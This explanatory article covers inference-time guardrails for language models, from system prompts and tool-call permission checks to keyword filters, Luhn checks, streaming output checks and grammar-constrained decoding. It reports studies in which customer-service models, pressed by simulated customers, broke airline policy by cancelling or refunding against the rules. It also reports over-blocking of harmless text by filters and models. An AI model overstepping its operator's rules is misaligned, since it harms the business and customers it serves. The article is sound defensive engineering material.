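# Guardrails for large language models: rules that constrain behaviour at inference time

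## What is a guardrail for a language model?

A guardrail for a language model is a check that runs while the model is in use and can block, change or redirect its input, output or actions. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes inputs such as a user's message and the model's reply, and determines whether and how to intervene. Because a guardrail leaves the model itself unchanged, companies that build on someone else's model and cannot alter it can still put their own code between it and their customers.

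Suppose an airline puts a language model behind its customer-service chat and lets it look up bookings, cancel them and pay refunds. The airline has three rules:

- Cancel a booking only for the person who owns it.
- Refund nothing once the passenger has flown any part of the trip.
- State no fact that is absent from the airline's records.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) discusses rules similar to all three in its study of τ²-Bench, a set of test tasks for customer-service assistants. Software can enforce some of these rules much more firmly than others, even though they look similar when written down.

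### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a unit of text that is often only part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, write the probability of a whole reply, given an opening text $W_0$, as a product of these steps:

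$$P(w_{1:T} \mid W_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $T$ is the length of the reply.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) explains that a setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities, with lower values favouring the most probable tokens and higher values spreading the probability more evenly. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

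None of these settings refers to a rule. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Top-k and top-p cut unlikely tokens to zero, but they filter by probability, not content, so they don't block a forbidden sentence that the model considers likely. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but the most probable answer can still break the rule.

### Why an instruction is not enforcement

The obvious way to impose the airline's rules is to write them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, describes them as the main control mechanism that product teams have and notes that companies rarely publish them. In the formula above, the system prompt is part of $W_0$. Adding "never refund a trip that the passenger has started" shifts the probabilities at every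 later step, usually in the right direction, but sets none of them to zero. If the instruction reduced wrongful refunds to one conversation in 1,000, an airline with 10,000 such conversations a month should still expect about ten wrongful refunds a month.

*One Battle After Another* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions over many turns. On a sample of 50 conversations, one model scored about 86% on a compliance measure with a system prompt that spelled out the task and 78% without it. Another model, Llama-4, did slightly better on a robustness measure without the prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines unwanted habits that models pick up from their training data. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made those habits much rarer but did not remove them.

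Hong and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks from τ²-Bench with the full policy in the system prompt. In some tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbids. GPT-4o broke at least one rule that code could have checked in 52% of runs. GPT-5 did so in 20%, and the researchers could not classify another 10% of its runs. Neither model is the newest any more, and the drop suggests that stronger models break rules less often. But an airline that wants to rule out wrongful cancellations altogether can't rely on a lower rate.

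Anthropic makes the same distinction in the manual for its programming tool, Claude Code. Users can give the model written instructions, which *How Claude remembers your project* describes as "context, not enforced configuration". For an action that must never happen, whatever the model's output, Anthropic points users to a hook, a piece of code that runs before the action and can stop it.

### Training and inference

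Developers can also change the model itself. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine which scores it computes for a given text. Training-time methods, such as reinforcement learning from human ratings, change the weights so that unwanted replies become less probable. Inference means running the finished model, and an inference-time guardrail leaves the weights unchanged. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls the results of training "embedded" rails, which a user cannot easily change afterwards, and contrasts them with programmable rails, which a developer can write and revise for a particular application. The paper recommends using both, especially when safety matters.

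The distinction between inference-time methods and training is not entirely clear. Wang and colleagues classify adding "steering vectors" to a model's internal activations during a run as an inference-time method, and this leaves the weights unchanged. They also include ROME, which corrects a stored fact by editing weights and so belongs with training if the distinction depends on whether the weights change.

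Like a written instruction, training makes a bad action less likely but, as Hong and colleagues stress, guarantees nothing about any particular action.

### Five places to put a check

The airline's assistant is an agent, a language model that acts through tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `cancel_ticket` with a ticket number. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This gives five places to put a guardrail.

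A guardrail can inspect the prompt before the model runs, filter the documents that the system retrieves for the model, remove tokens that would break a formal rule as the model chooses each one, inspect the finished answer before the user reads it, and inspect a tool call before the function runs. Vendors' lists differ slightly. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* also has five items, but it lists the course of the dialogue instead of token choice. Other toolkits, including Guidance and LMQL, specialise in token choice. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its survey of guardrail software.

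Here is what each position can do for the airline's three rules.

| Where the check acts | Only the owner cancels | No refund after flying | No fact outside the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Turns away some bad requests, but the model may still name the wrong booking later | Turns away some bad requests | Little use |
| Retrieved documents | Withholds other passengers' records | Supplies the flight's status, but cannot stop a refund | Keeps unreliable sources out, but cannot stop invention |
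| Choice of each token | Can limit the ticket number to the customer's own bookings | Can exclude the refund function from the calls on offer | Controls form, not truth |
| Finished answer | Too late, the booking is gone | Can catch a promise of a refund, not a payment | Can compare the answer with the records |
| Tool call | Compares customer and owner | Reads the flight's status | Does not see what the customer is told |

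The tool call is the natural place to enforce the ownership rule. The original `cancel_ticket` function in τ²-Bench takes only a ticket number. Hong and colleagues added a user number and let the function proceed only if that user owns the ticket. The airline should take the user number from the login, because if the model fills it in from what the customer typed, an impostor can get through by typing the owner's number. The refund rule works in much the same way, except that the function looks up the flight's status instead of comparing user numbers. The model may still write "we will refund you" in the chat, which breaks no rule about payments but may cost the airline money. In a 2024 case that Hong and colleagues cite, Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

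The rule about facts is harder to enforce because the wording of a claim doesn't show whether it is true, false or unsupported. Hong and colleagues classify the τ²-Bench version as a rule that code probably cannot enforce. Code can still cover some cases. After a cancellation, for example, the system can replace the model's message with a fixed summary filled in from the database. For open conversation, the airline must rely on a second model to check the finished answer against the records, and that model can also be wrong.

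A check also has to run at the step that creates the risk. OpenAI's software kit for agents lets several agents pass work to one another, but it runs input checks only on the first agent in a chain and output checks only on the last. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

### What happens after a violation

The bluntest response is to block the offending text and show a stock message instead. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes this option and a milder one, masking, which replaces only the sensitive parts with placeholders and lets the rest through. An example from Guardrails AI, an open-source library, turns "my name is John Doe" into "my name is <PERSON>" and masks an email address in the same way.

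A guardrail can also rewrite text. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* mentions checks that rephrase a user's message before the model receives it. The Guardrails AI library can trim a rude reply, though automatic repairs can be crude, as when "damn you!" becomes "you!" The system can also ask the model to try again, ideally giving the reason for the refusal. OpenAI lets a check on a tool reject the call with a message that can guide the agent's next step. In the airline tests, Hong and colleagues saw agents use such messages to find a permitted way to finish the task.

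As a last resort, a guardrail can refer a decision to a person. In OpenAI's worked example, the run pauses before executing a call that cancels an order. The application approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from where it stopped. An airline could reserve human review for cases its rules do not settle, such as when it cancels the return flight of a passenger who has already flown the outward leg.

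### Symbolic and neural guardrails

A symbolic guardrail runs explicit rules as ordinary code, with no learned model in the decision. A neural guardrail relies on a learned model, such as a classifier or a judge model, which is a language model used to check whether another model's output or action breaks a written rule. The ownership check is symbolic, so a programmer can read it and work out its result for every pair of customer and ticket. Nobody can do that for a judge model, which produces its verdict from the same kind of token probabilities as the model it judges. However, a judge model can apply rules for which no one has written adequate code, such as the one about unsupported facts.

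Products that vendors sell as guardrails often combine symbolic and probabilistic checks. AWS offers word filters that look for exact matches, which is purely symbolic, and a probabilistic filter for personal information. The Guardrails AI library has a symbolic core that can call classifiers, such as one that detects toxic language. The sample input guardrail in OpenAI's guide is a language model instructed to detect whether the user wants help with maths homework.

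Academic labels for guardrails can mislead. Dong and colleagues class Llama Guard, a Meta model that sorts messages and replies into safe and unsafe categories, as "neural-symbolic" because its inputs and outputs are symbols. But the classification is still done by a learned model, and they note that the results depend on how well that model understands the categories.

### Two kinds of error

A guardrail can miss a violation, for example by letting an assistant cancel a stranger's booking. It can also block something the rules permit, and the share of permitted items it blocks is its false positive rate. Neither this rate nor the share of violations missed means much alone, because a guardrail that blocks everything misses no violations but has a false positive rate of 100%.

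Rebedea and colleagues tested a system that uses a language model to check both inputs and outputs. It blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. Without the checks, the underlying model already blocked 93% of the harmful requests. The test set differs from real traffic because it held equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests, and the harmful ones were drawn from the most blatant examples. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates applied to 100,000 messages would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of all blocks would be mistakes.

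A guardrail can let through an unsafe answer or refuse a harmless request, and reducing one error often increases the other. *PL-Guard* (2026) combines a learned model, which estimates how likely a reply is to have certain features, with explicit rules that turn those estimates into a verdict. It let through far fewer unsafe answers than a plain judge model but refused more harmless requests.

Symbolic guardrails also make both errors, but for different reasons. A filter for a competitor's name misses a misspelling. The ownership check turns away a traveller whose personal assistant made the booking under the assistant's own name. In that case, the code correctly applies the airline's rule, and the error comes from the rule itself.

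### A short history

Keyword filters, which search a text for words on a list, are the oldest form and are still sold. Designers of commercial chatbots had much tighter control, using tools such as Rasa and Google's DialogFlow. According to Rebedea and colleagues, these systems matched each message to one of a fixed set of intents and replied from a fixed set of answers, which was safe but rigid and took a lot of work to maintain. Language models that write freely removed that control, and toolkits meant to restore some of it appeared in 2023, including Llama Guard, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails. Dong and colleagues reviewed those three in early 2024 and thought that they supplied only basic infrastructure, and that nobody had yet studied closely how to build a satisfactory guardrail with it. Attention then moved from what models write to what agents do. Hong and colleagues list systems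 from 2025 that include AgentSpec, which restricts the order in which an agent may call its tools, and FIDES, which tracks where confidential data flows. Both borrow from software security, where programmers have long checked permissions before an action runs.

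## How do rules on finished text work?

The simplest guardrails are rules that code applies to a complete prompt or a finished answer. Suppose the airline never wants its assistant to quote a fee, because fees change often and the website shows the current ones. A programmer might start by banning the word "fee".

### Scanning text with an automaton

A regular expression is a compact notation for a pattern of characters. The expression `fee` matches those three letters, and `[0-9]{4}` matches any four digits in a row. Software can turn the pattern into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states (four for `fee`) and a table that gives the next state for each character it reads.

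| Current state | Next character "f" | Next character "e" | Any other character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: nothing yet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: just read "f" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2: just read "fe" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3: found "fee" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the text "free fee", the automaton starts in state 0 and moves through states 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it reports a match at the eighth character. It reads each character once, so a text twice as long takes twice as long to scan. In 1975 Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick showed how to combine a list of phrases into one automaton that finds all of them in a single pass.

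Some software instead matches a pattern by trying one way to fit it to the text and backing up to try another when that fails. Russ Cox (2011), in *RegEx/string performance benchmarks*, contrasted the matcher in the programming language Go, whose running time grows in proportion to the text, with those then used in Python and Ruby. The Python and Ruby matchers were usually fast, but their running time grew exponentially on some inputs. Such growth is a weakness in a guardrail because a stranger could stall a carelessly written check with one crafted message. Cox's own matcher, RE2, uses automata. *Regex engine internals as a library* explains that RE2 leaves out pattern features that nobody knows how to run efficiently.

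The automaton above also finds "fee" in "coffee", so the assistant could no longer use the word "coffee". Programmers usually fix this by requiring a word boundary on both sides of the match. But then the pattern misses "fees", and even after the programmer adds that word, it still misses "surcharge".

### Checking a card number

Card numbers suit this kind of rule much better, because they have a fixed format and end in a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits with the Luhn algorithm. A technical note from Cisco describes a filter that first looks for a pattern and then checks the digits. For 16-digit cards, the pattern is four groups of four digits, with the number starting with 4, 51 to 55, or 6011.

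One of Cisco's examples, 4321 9999 9999 9995, passes the pattern because it has the right grouping and begins with 4. The Luhn test then doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and adds up all the digits, so that a doubled 9 counts as 1 + 8.

| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 4 3 2 1 | 9 9 9 9 | 9 9 9 9 | 9 9 9 5 |
| After doubling | 8 3 4 1 | 18 9 18 9 | 18 9 18 9 | 18 9 18 5 |
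| Sum of the digits | 16 | 36 | 36 | 32 |

The total is 120, a multiple of 10, so the number is valid. If someone swaps two digits by typing 4231 at the start, the total becomes 121 and the number fails. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit passes, so the test rejects nine in ten random numbers that fit the pattern.

After a candidate fails, the software must also resume the search just after the candidate's start, not after its end, or it can miss a valid number. In the string 9999 4321 9999 9999 9995 1234 5678 9000, a simple scan for four groups of digits picks out the first four groups and then the last four. Neither set is a card number, but the valid number from the example overlaps both.

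A number that passes both tests may never have been issued, as Regular-Expressions.info points out. The filter also misses digits written out as words, since Luhn designed his test to catch typing errors, not evasion. Some other identifiers have no check digit. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the reference list for a tool that finds personal data, gives "pattern match and checksum" as the method for card numbers but only pattern and context for US passport numbers. Any nine-digit order number fits the passport pattern, so the tool has to rely on nearby words such as "passport".

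### Checking structured answers

Models often pass data to other software in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values. A schema lists the fields an answer must contain, the type of each value and sometimes the range allowed. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, a model turns an order worded like speech, for a burger, two large fries and a drink, into a list of items and quantities. The schema requires each quantity to be between 1 and 10.

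The schema rejects an answer with 20 portions of fries but accepts one with three, even though the customer asked for two, because it holds no information about what the customer said. It is also applied only after the model has finished, whereas a grammar applied during generation can prevent malformed JSON.

### Rejecting an answer and asking again

Guardrails AI calls each check a validator, and the developer chooses what the library does when one fails. By default, it logs the failure and passes the text on unchanged.

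The `reask` option sends the model a new prompt with the validator's error message. If the output contains the banned word "damn", for example, the message includes the rejected text and the list of banned words. The `num_reasks` setting limits the number of further attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

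$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, this gives $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$, or 99.2%. The system makes 1.24 calls per request on average, because 20% of requests need a second call and 4% need a third. Eight requests in 1,000 fail all three times, so the developer needs a fallback.

The attempts are rarely independent, though. If 80% of requests always succeed and 20% always fail, the success rate on the first try is also 80%, but allowing three tries doesn't raise it. Conversely, the error message can make the second attempt more likely to succeed than the first.

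Retries also give violations more chances to get through. If a validator misses 5% of forbidden answers and the model produces a forbidden answer every time, the probability that one gets through within three independent tries is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. A user who keeps rephrasing a forbidden request raises the probability in the same way.

An answer can pass validation and still be useless. In one Guardrails AI example, a developer asks for a made-up person and email address while a validator forbids personal information. After one retry, the model returns a "fictional person" whose name and email address are placeholders. For complex applications, the library's *Error and Remediation* recommends raising an exception instead, so that the developer's code can choose the next step based on which validator failed.

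### Why word rules miss paraphrase and block innocent text

Code can enforce a list of banned phrasings exactly, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats such lists this way. But the airline's rule against quoting prices is about meaning. The filter allows "Changing the flight will cost you another forty euros" because it contains no banned word, and blocks "I can't quote the fee, but you'll find it on our website", which is exactly what the airline wants its assistant to write.

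Adding words to the list catches more violations and usually blocks more innocent text as well. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, faced this problem when they built a guardrail for school chatbots from about 20,000 harmful keywords. They scored each word $w$ by how much more often it appears in unsafe messages than in safe ones:

$$S(w)=\frac{\bigl(N_{\text{unsafe}}(w)+1\bigr)/\bigl(N_{\text{unsafe}}(\neg w)+1\bigr)}{\bigl(N_{\text{safe}}(w)+1\bigr)/\bigl(N_{\text{safe}}(\neg w)+1\bigr)}$$

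Here $N(w)$ counts the messages that contain the word, $N(\neg w)$ counts those that don't, and the added 1s prevent division by zero. With 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe messages, a word found in 50 unsafe messages and one safe message scores about 27, while a word found in 50 unsafe and 40 safe messages scores about 1.3. Only the highest-scoring words block a message outright. For the others, the system first runs a learned classifier, which Fei and colleagues also use to catch metaphor, irony and substituted words that keyword filters tend to miss.

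### How much innocent text a word list can block

The best-documented case is the filtering of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators discarded every page that contained a word on a blocklist, which was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 of the discarded pages and grouped them by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still have been discarded as intended, since the list was also meant to catch hateful and obscene language.

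The same study found that, in a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English but 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned these dialect labels, so they may be less reliable for web pages. A web page has many more chances to match the blocklist than a chat message does, so a chatbot using the same list would probably block a smaller share of its traffic.

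Newer lists involve the same compromise. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist of terms, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", for removing stories and essays about hostile AI from training data. Its designers wanted to catch all 230 examples they had labelled while discarding less than 10% of the training data. The list mainly caught documents about science, software, biology, the military and government.

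Language models also over-block, even when a comment contains no offensive words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o would label harmless online comments as toxic. GPT-4o wrongly flagged comments with offensive terms at a higher rate, but roughly half of its false alarms came from comments without any. The split is approximate because GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments into the two groups. Still, the result suggests that replacing a word list with a model would leave many false alarms.

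### When violations are rare

Most blocks can be mistakes when violations are rare, as the earlier estimate from Rebedea and colleagues' error rates showed. To see which of the two error rates matters more, take a million messages, of which 0.1% are forbidden. A filter that catches 95% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted messages gives these results:

| | Forbidden messages | Permitted messages |
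| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 |

The filter blocks 10,940 messages, but only 950 of them (8.7%) are forbidden. At one minute per message, an employee would need about 182 hours to review everything it blocked.

Catching more violations hardly changes the share of blocks that are correct. Catching all 1,000 would raise it only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, because permitted messages far outnumber forbidden ones. The Luhn test is so useful because it reduces false positives. If the 9,990 false alarms were random 16-digit order numbers that fit the card pattern, the test would clear about nine in ten of them and still catch every correctly typed card number.

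### Text that appears while the model writes

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model produces it. A check on the complete answer then comes too late to keep the user from seeing harmful text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) calls such a check full detection and contrasts it with partial detection, which can stop a harmful answer midway but has to judge it from incomplete text.

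NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* divides the answer into chunks of 200 tokens by default. The user receives each chunk before it is checked, so if a chunk fails the check, the stream stops but the user already has the offending text. Developers can have the check run first, in which case the user never receives a blocked chunk but has to wait for each check.

Each check after the first also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so that a sentence split between two chunks appears whole in one check. The second check, for example, covers tokens 151 to 400. If an answer opens with "the following claims are all false" and lists them over several paragraphs, the second check covers false claims without the sentence that says they are false.

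An automaton solves this problem for a fixed phrase. The software keeps the automaton's state from one chunk to the next and holds back only characters that might be the start of a match. For "fee", it never holds back more than two letters. A rule about meaning has no such limit on how much text to hold back, because a later sentence can always change how a reader should understand an earlier one.

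Developers who use learned checks have to decide how much text to collect first. Checking every token gives the earliest warning, but *SentGuard* (2026) reports that fragments produce unstable verdicts and frequent false positives, and proposes checking whole sentences before releasing them. Guardrails AI's *Streaming* also describes waiting for a sentence as the default. According to *FreoStream* (2026), the missing text leads streaming checks to block sensitive but harmless content and makes them easier to trick. Both papers promote their own alternatives, but incomplete text is hard to judge regardless of their results.

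Streaming also limits what a guardrail can do after a violation. In Guardrails AI, logging and exceptions work with streamed text, but asking the model again, repairing, filtering and withholding the answer do not. If the answer goes to another program instead of a person, the developer can usually avoid these problems by waiting for the whole text.

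## How can a rule control each token as it is chosen?

Constrained decoding applies a formal rule while the model generates text. Before choosing each token, the software excludes any that would make it impossible to finish the text in a permitted form.

### One answer, token by token

Suppose a customer who owns tickets 417 and 482 asks the airline's assistant to cancel ticket 530, which belongs to someone else. The assistant must answer in JSON, and the airline permits only `{"ticket":417}`, `{"ticket":482}` and `{"ticket":null}`, where `null` means there is nothing to cancel.

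The software turns this rule into a finite automaton, like the one for the word "fee". Then it repeats five steps:

1. Note the automaton's state after the text so far.
2. Find the tokens that lead from this state to a live state, which is a state from which some further text reaches a permitted ending.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.
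5. Draw a token, append it to the text and move the automaton to its new state.

The second step follows the definition of a valid token in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025). After the opening `{"ticket":`, the model's probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted ending still possible? | Probability after masking |
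| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `5` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `null` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.50 |
| `41` | 0.12 | Yes | 0.30 |
| `48` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.15 |
| `4` | 0.02 | Yes | 0.05 |

The four permitted tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.40. If it draws `41`, only `7` can come next, followed by the closing bracket and the end-of-text token. No temperature setting can produce ticket 530, because the probability of `5` is now exactly zero.

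The rule doesn't rank the permitted answers, though. In this example, half of all runs would name one of the customer's own tickets, which nobody asked to cancel. If the programmer had left out `null`, every run would name one, so a rule this strict needs to include a way to decline.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a formula for masking. In the notation used earlier for the model's probabilities, it is

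$$q(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}) = \frac{P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)\; m(w_t)}{\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)\; m(v)}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, and the mask $m(v)$ is 1 if some continuation completes the text after token $v$ and 0 if none does. In practice, the software sets the scores of excluded tokens to minus infinity before applying softmax, which has the same effect. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities at each step, but the probabilities of complete answers can differ from the model's own.

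### Nested structures

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't match brackets nested to any depth. To close five brackets, it needs a state that records five open ones, and a sixth bracket would require yet another state. JSON allows unlimited nesting, as do programming languages. Programmers describe such formats with a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves. Two rules are enough for a number inside any number of square brackets:

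- A value is either a number, or `[` followed by a value and then `]`.
- A number is one or more digits.

An automaton for this grammar needs a stack, a memory in which the software adds and removes items only at the top. Reading `[` adds an item and reading `]` removes one. After `[[7`, the stack holds two items. The mask then permits another digit or `]`, but it doesn't permit the text to end until the stack is empty.

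*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) presents an engine of the same name built on this principle. The engine has a small finite automaton for each grammar rule and a stack that records where to continue once a rule is complete. When the text so far fits the grammar in several ways, the engine keeps a stack for each and permits any token that at least one stack permits.

Many schemas limit how deeply their fields can nest, and a regular expression is enough for those. Outlines, an open-source library that Willard and Louf (2023) presented in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, converts JSON schemas to regular expressions.

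### Tokens that don't match the grammar's symbols

Programmers write grammars in terms of symbols such as names, numbers and brackets, but the boundaries of a model's tokens often don't match those of the symbols. Willard and Louf use the start of a Python function, `def foo():`, as an example. The tokens `d` and `ef` are fragments of the keyword `def`, while the token `oo(` completes the name `foo` and opens a bracket.

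Engines often divide the work between a lexer, which groups characters into symbols, and a parser, which checks the order of the symbols. Özgü and colleagues trace both in SynCode, another open-source engine, as a model writes an expression that begins `(bvand`. After the tokens `(`, `b` and `v`, the parser has processed only the bracket, because the next symbol is incomplete. But the lexer has narrowed that symbol to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`, so the engine can rule out a token such as `x`, which it could not do from the parser's state alone.

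A token can contain only part of a character, because computers store many accented letters and all emoji as several bytes. XGrammar's automaton therefore reads bytes.

These details affect correctness as well as speed. Dong and colleagues point out that when Outlines works with a full grammar, it considers only the most recent symbol and can misjudge a token that spans several symbols. They were promoting a competing engine, but a token like `oo(` shows how such an error could arise.

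### How engines compute the mask quickly

The most direct method tests every token in the vocabulary at every step, and Meta's open Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Outlines, SynCode and XGrammar do part of this work before generation starts.

For a regular rule, the set of permitted tokens depends only on the automaton's state. Outlines therefore tries every token from every state in advance and stores the results in an index. During generation, it looks up the current state in the index, and the average time this takes doesn't depend on the vocabulary's size. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. In the starting state, the index lists every token except `A`. After `.2`, it lists only `42` and `1`, because a number can't have two decimal points.

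Building the index can take longer than writing the answer. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured a median preparation time for Outlines of 3.5 seconds on function-call schemas and 8 seconds on medium-sized schemas from GitHub. The grammar engine in llama.cpp, a program for running open models, needed only 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, but it does more of its computation during generation.

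SynCode extends the idea of a lookup table to context-free grammars. Its table covers sequences of symbols, so it can handle tokens that span more than one. Dong and colleagues note that SynCode has to process the whole vocabulary beforehand, which takes a lot of computation. The time it adds during generation varies with the task. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Stay Within Your Bounds*. Writing a logical formula took 0.30 seconds with SynCode and 0.29 without it, while a JSON answer took 3.05 seconds with SynCode and 1.74 without it.

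XGrammar's stack can grow without limit, so no table can list every possible stack. But for most tokens, the top of the stack is enough to decide whether the grammar allows the token. With Llama 3.1 and a grammar for JSON, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens depended on the rest of the stack. Such a token finishes one structure and continues in the one around it, as `]}` does. XGrammar also works out in advance what can follow each rule, which reduced that number to 120.

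Dong and colleagues measured the time per mask as they added one improvement after another:

| Engine after each improvement | Time per mask |
| --- | --- |
| Tests every token | 65.8 ms |
| Merges equivalent automaton states | 38.3 ms |
| Looks up tokens that the top of the stack decides | 0.154 ms |
| Merges small grammar rules into larger ones | 0.035 ms |
| Excludes tokens by what can follow each rule | 0.018 ms |

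In a separate test on an Nvidia H100 GPU, the model needed about 6 milliseconds per token, so a mask that took 65.8 milliseconds to compute would have accounted for most of the time per token. The finished XGrammar engine also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. Switching it on raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

These JSON results do not carry over to every grammar. Collura and colleagues dropped XGrammar from their test on SQL, the standard language for database queries, because it took up to 20 seconds per token.

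A constraint can also save time. After `{"ticket":41`, the rest of the airline's answer is fixed, so software such as the open-source library Guidance can write it without running the model for each token. On the schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance and 15.4 without a constraint.

### Rules that change with every request

Each of the airline's customers owns different tickets, so the rule about ticket numbers changes with each conversation. An engine that prepares a complete grammar in advance would have to prepare a new one each time. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar problem with 100 requests, each offering the model 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. The engine could not reuse any complete grammar between requests, but it could reuse about 80% of the parts.

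XGrammar-2 stores masks for these parts and can delay computing others until generation reaches them. In a test with function calls, it cut preparation time from more than 1,000 milliseconds to about 10.

The grammar for a tool call shouldn't restrict the ordinary text an agent writes between calls. XGrammar-2 scans this text for tags that open a call, using the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which finds many phrases in one pass. When a tag appears, XGrammar-2 enforces the grammar for that function's arguments until the call ends, and then the agent can write freely again.

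SGLang and vLLM, open-source programs that serve models to many users at once, both include XGrammar-2, and SGLang also supports Outlines. Masking requires the scores of all tokens. Commercial interfaces do not usually give customers these scores, so the vendor has to apply the mask. OpenAI, for example, lets developers submit a JSON schema with a request.

### What masking guarantees

If the engine enforces exactly the intended rule and the model reaches the end-of-text token, the answer will satisfy the rule, whatever the model, prompt or temperature.

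The guarantee is weaker for unfinished text. Masking ensures only that the text so far can still be completed in a way that follows the rule, but services usually limit the number of tokens in an answer. If generation stops at `{"ticket":41`, every token was permitted, yet the result isn't valid JSON. Free-text fields make this more likely because the model can keep adding words without breaking the rule.

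A parser will reject a JSON answer that is cut off partway, but a database might accept a truncated command. If a model is writing `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE ticket = 417` and reaches its token limit after `bookings`, the shortened command is still valid SQL, and running it would delete every booking. Developers should therefore check why generation stopped before they use the result.

### Tracking the distance to a valid ending

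In August 2026, Collura and colleagues published a decoder called SWYB, which counts how many tokens the model still needs to finish. They explain it with a small language whose texts are balanced brackets followed by `x`, such as `x`, `()x` or `(())x`. Suppose each character is one token and the limit is three tokens.

| Text so far | Shortest ending | Tokens needed | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
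| `(` | `)x` | 2 | 2 |
| `((` | `))x` | 3 | 1 |
| `()` | `x` | 1 | 1 |

A plain mask permits `((` and even `(((`, where the token limit cuts off the text. SWYB discards `((` because completing it takes three more tokens and only one is left. The only remaining text that starts with a bracket is `()x`.

Before generation, SWYB computes these distances for all stacks up to a chosen height $H$. During generation, it keeps the $M$ most promising partial texts (beam search). At each step, it considers the model's most probable tokens, plus some chosen using the grammar, and discards any that would lead too far from a valid ending. It can also raise the scores of tokens that help finish the text.

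The theorem concerns a limit of $T$ tokens and the estimated distance $d_H(e_0)$ from the starting point $e_0$ to a valid ending. It has two parts:

- Every answer that SWYB returns obeys the grammar.
- If $d_H(e_0) \le T$, SWYB returns at least one answer.

The proof shows that, after $k$ steps, at least one partial text is either finished or has an estimated distance of at most $T-k$. This is true at the start by assumption. Each estimate comes from an actual way to finish the text, and SWYB always includes the first token of that ending among its candidates. Choosing this token uses one of the $T$ tokens allowed and brings the ending at least one token closer. Beam search may drop this partial text for others, but those have all passed the same test. After $T$ steps no tokens are left, so any remaining text must be finished.

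The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the language model, and it works even with $M=1$. It requires that the estimate never fall below the true distance and that $H$ be large enough for the precomputed distances to include at least one complete answer. If SWYB can't find an ending within the limit, it reports this instead of returning a broken answer.

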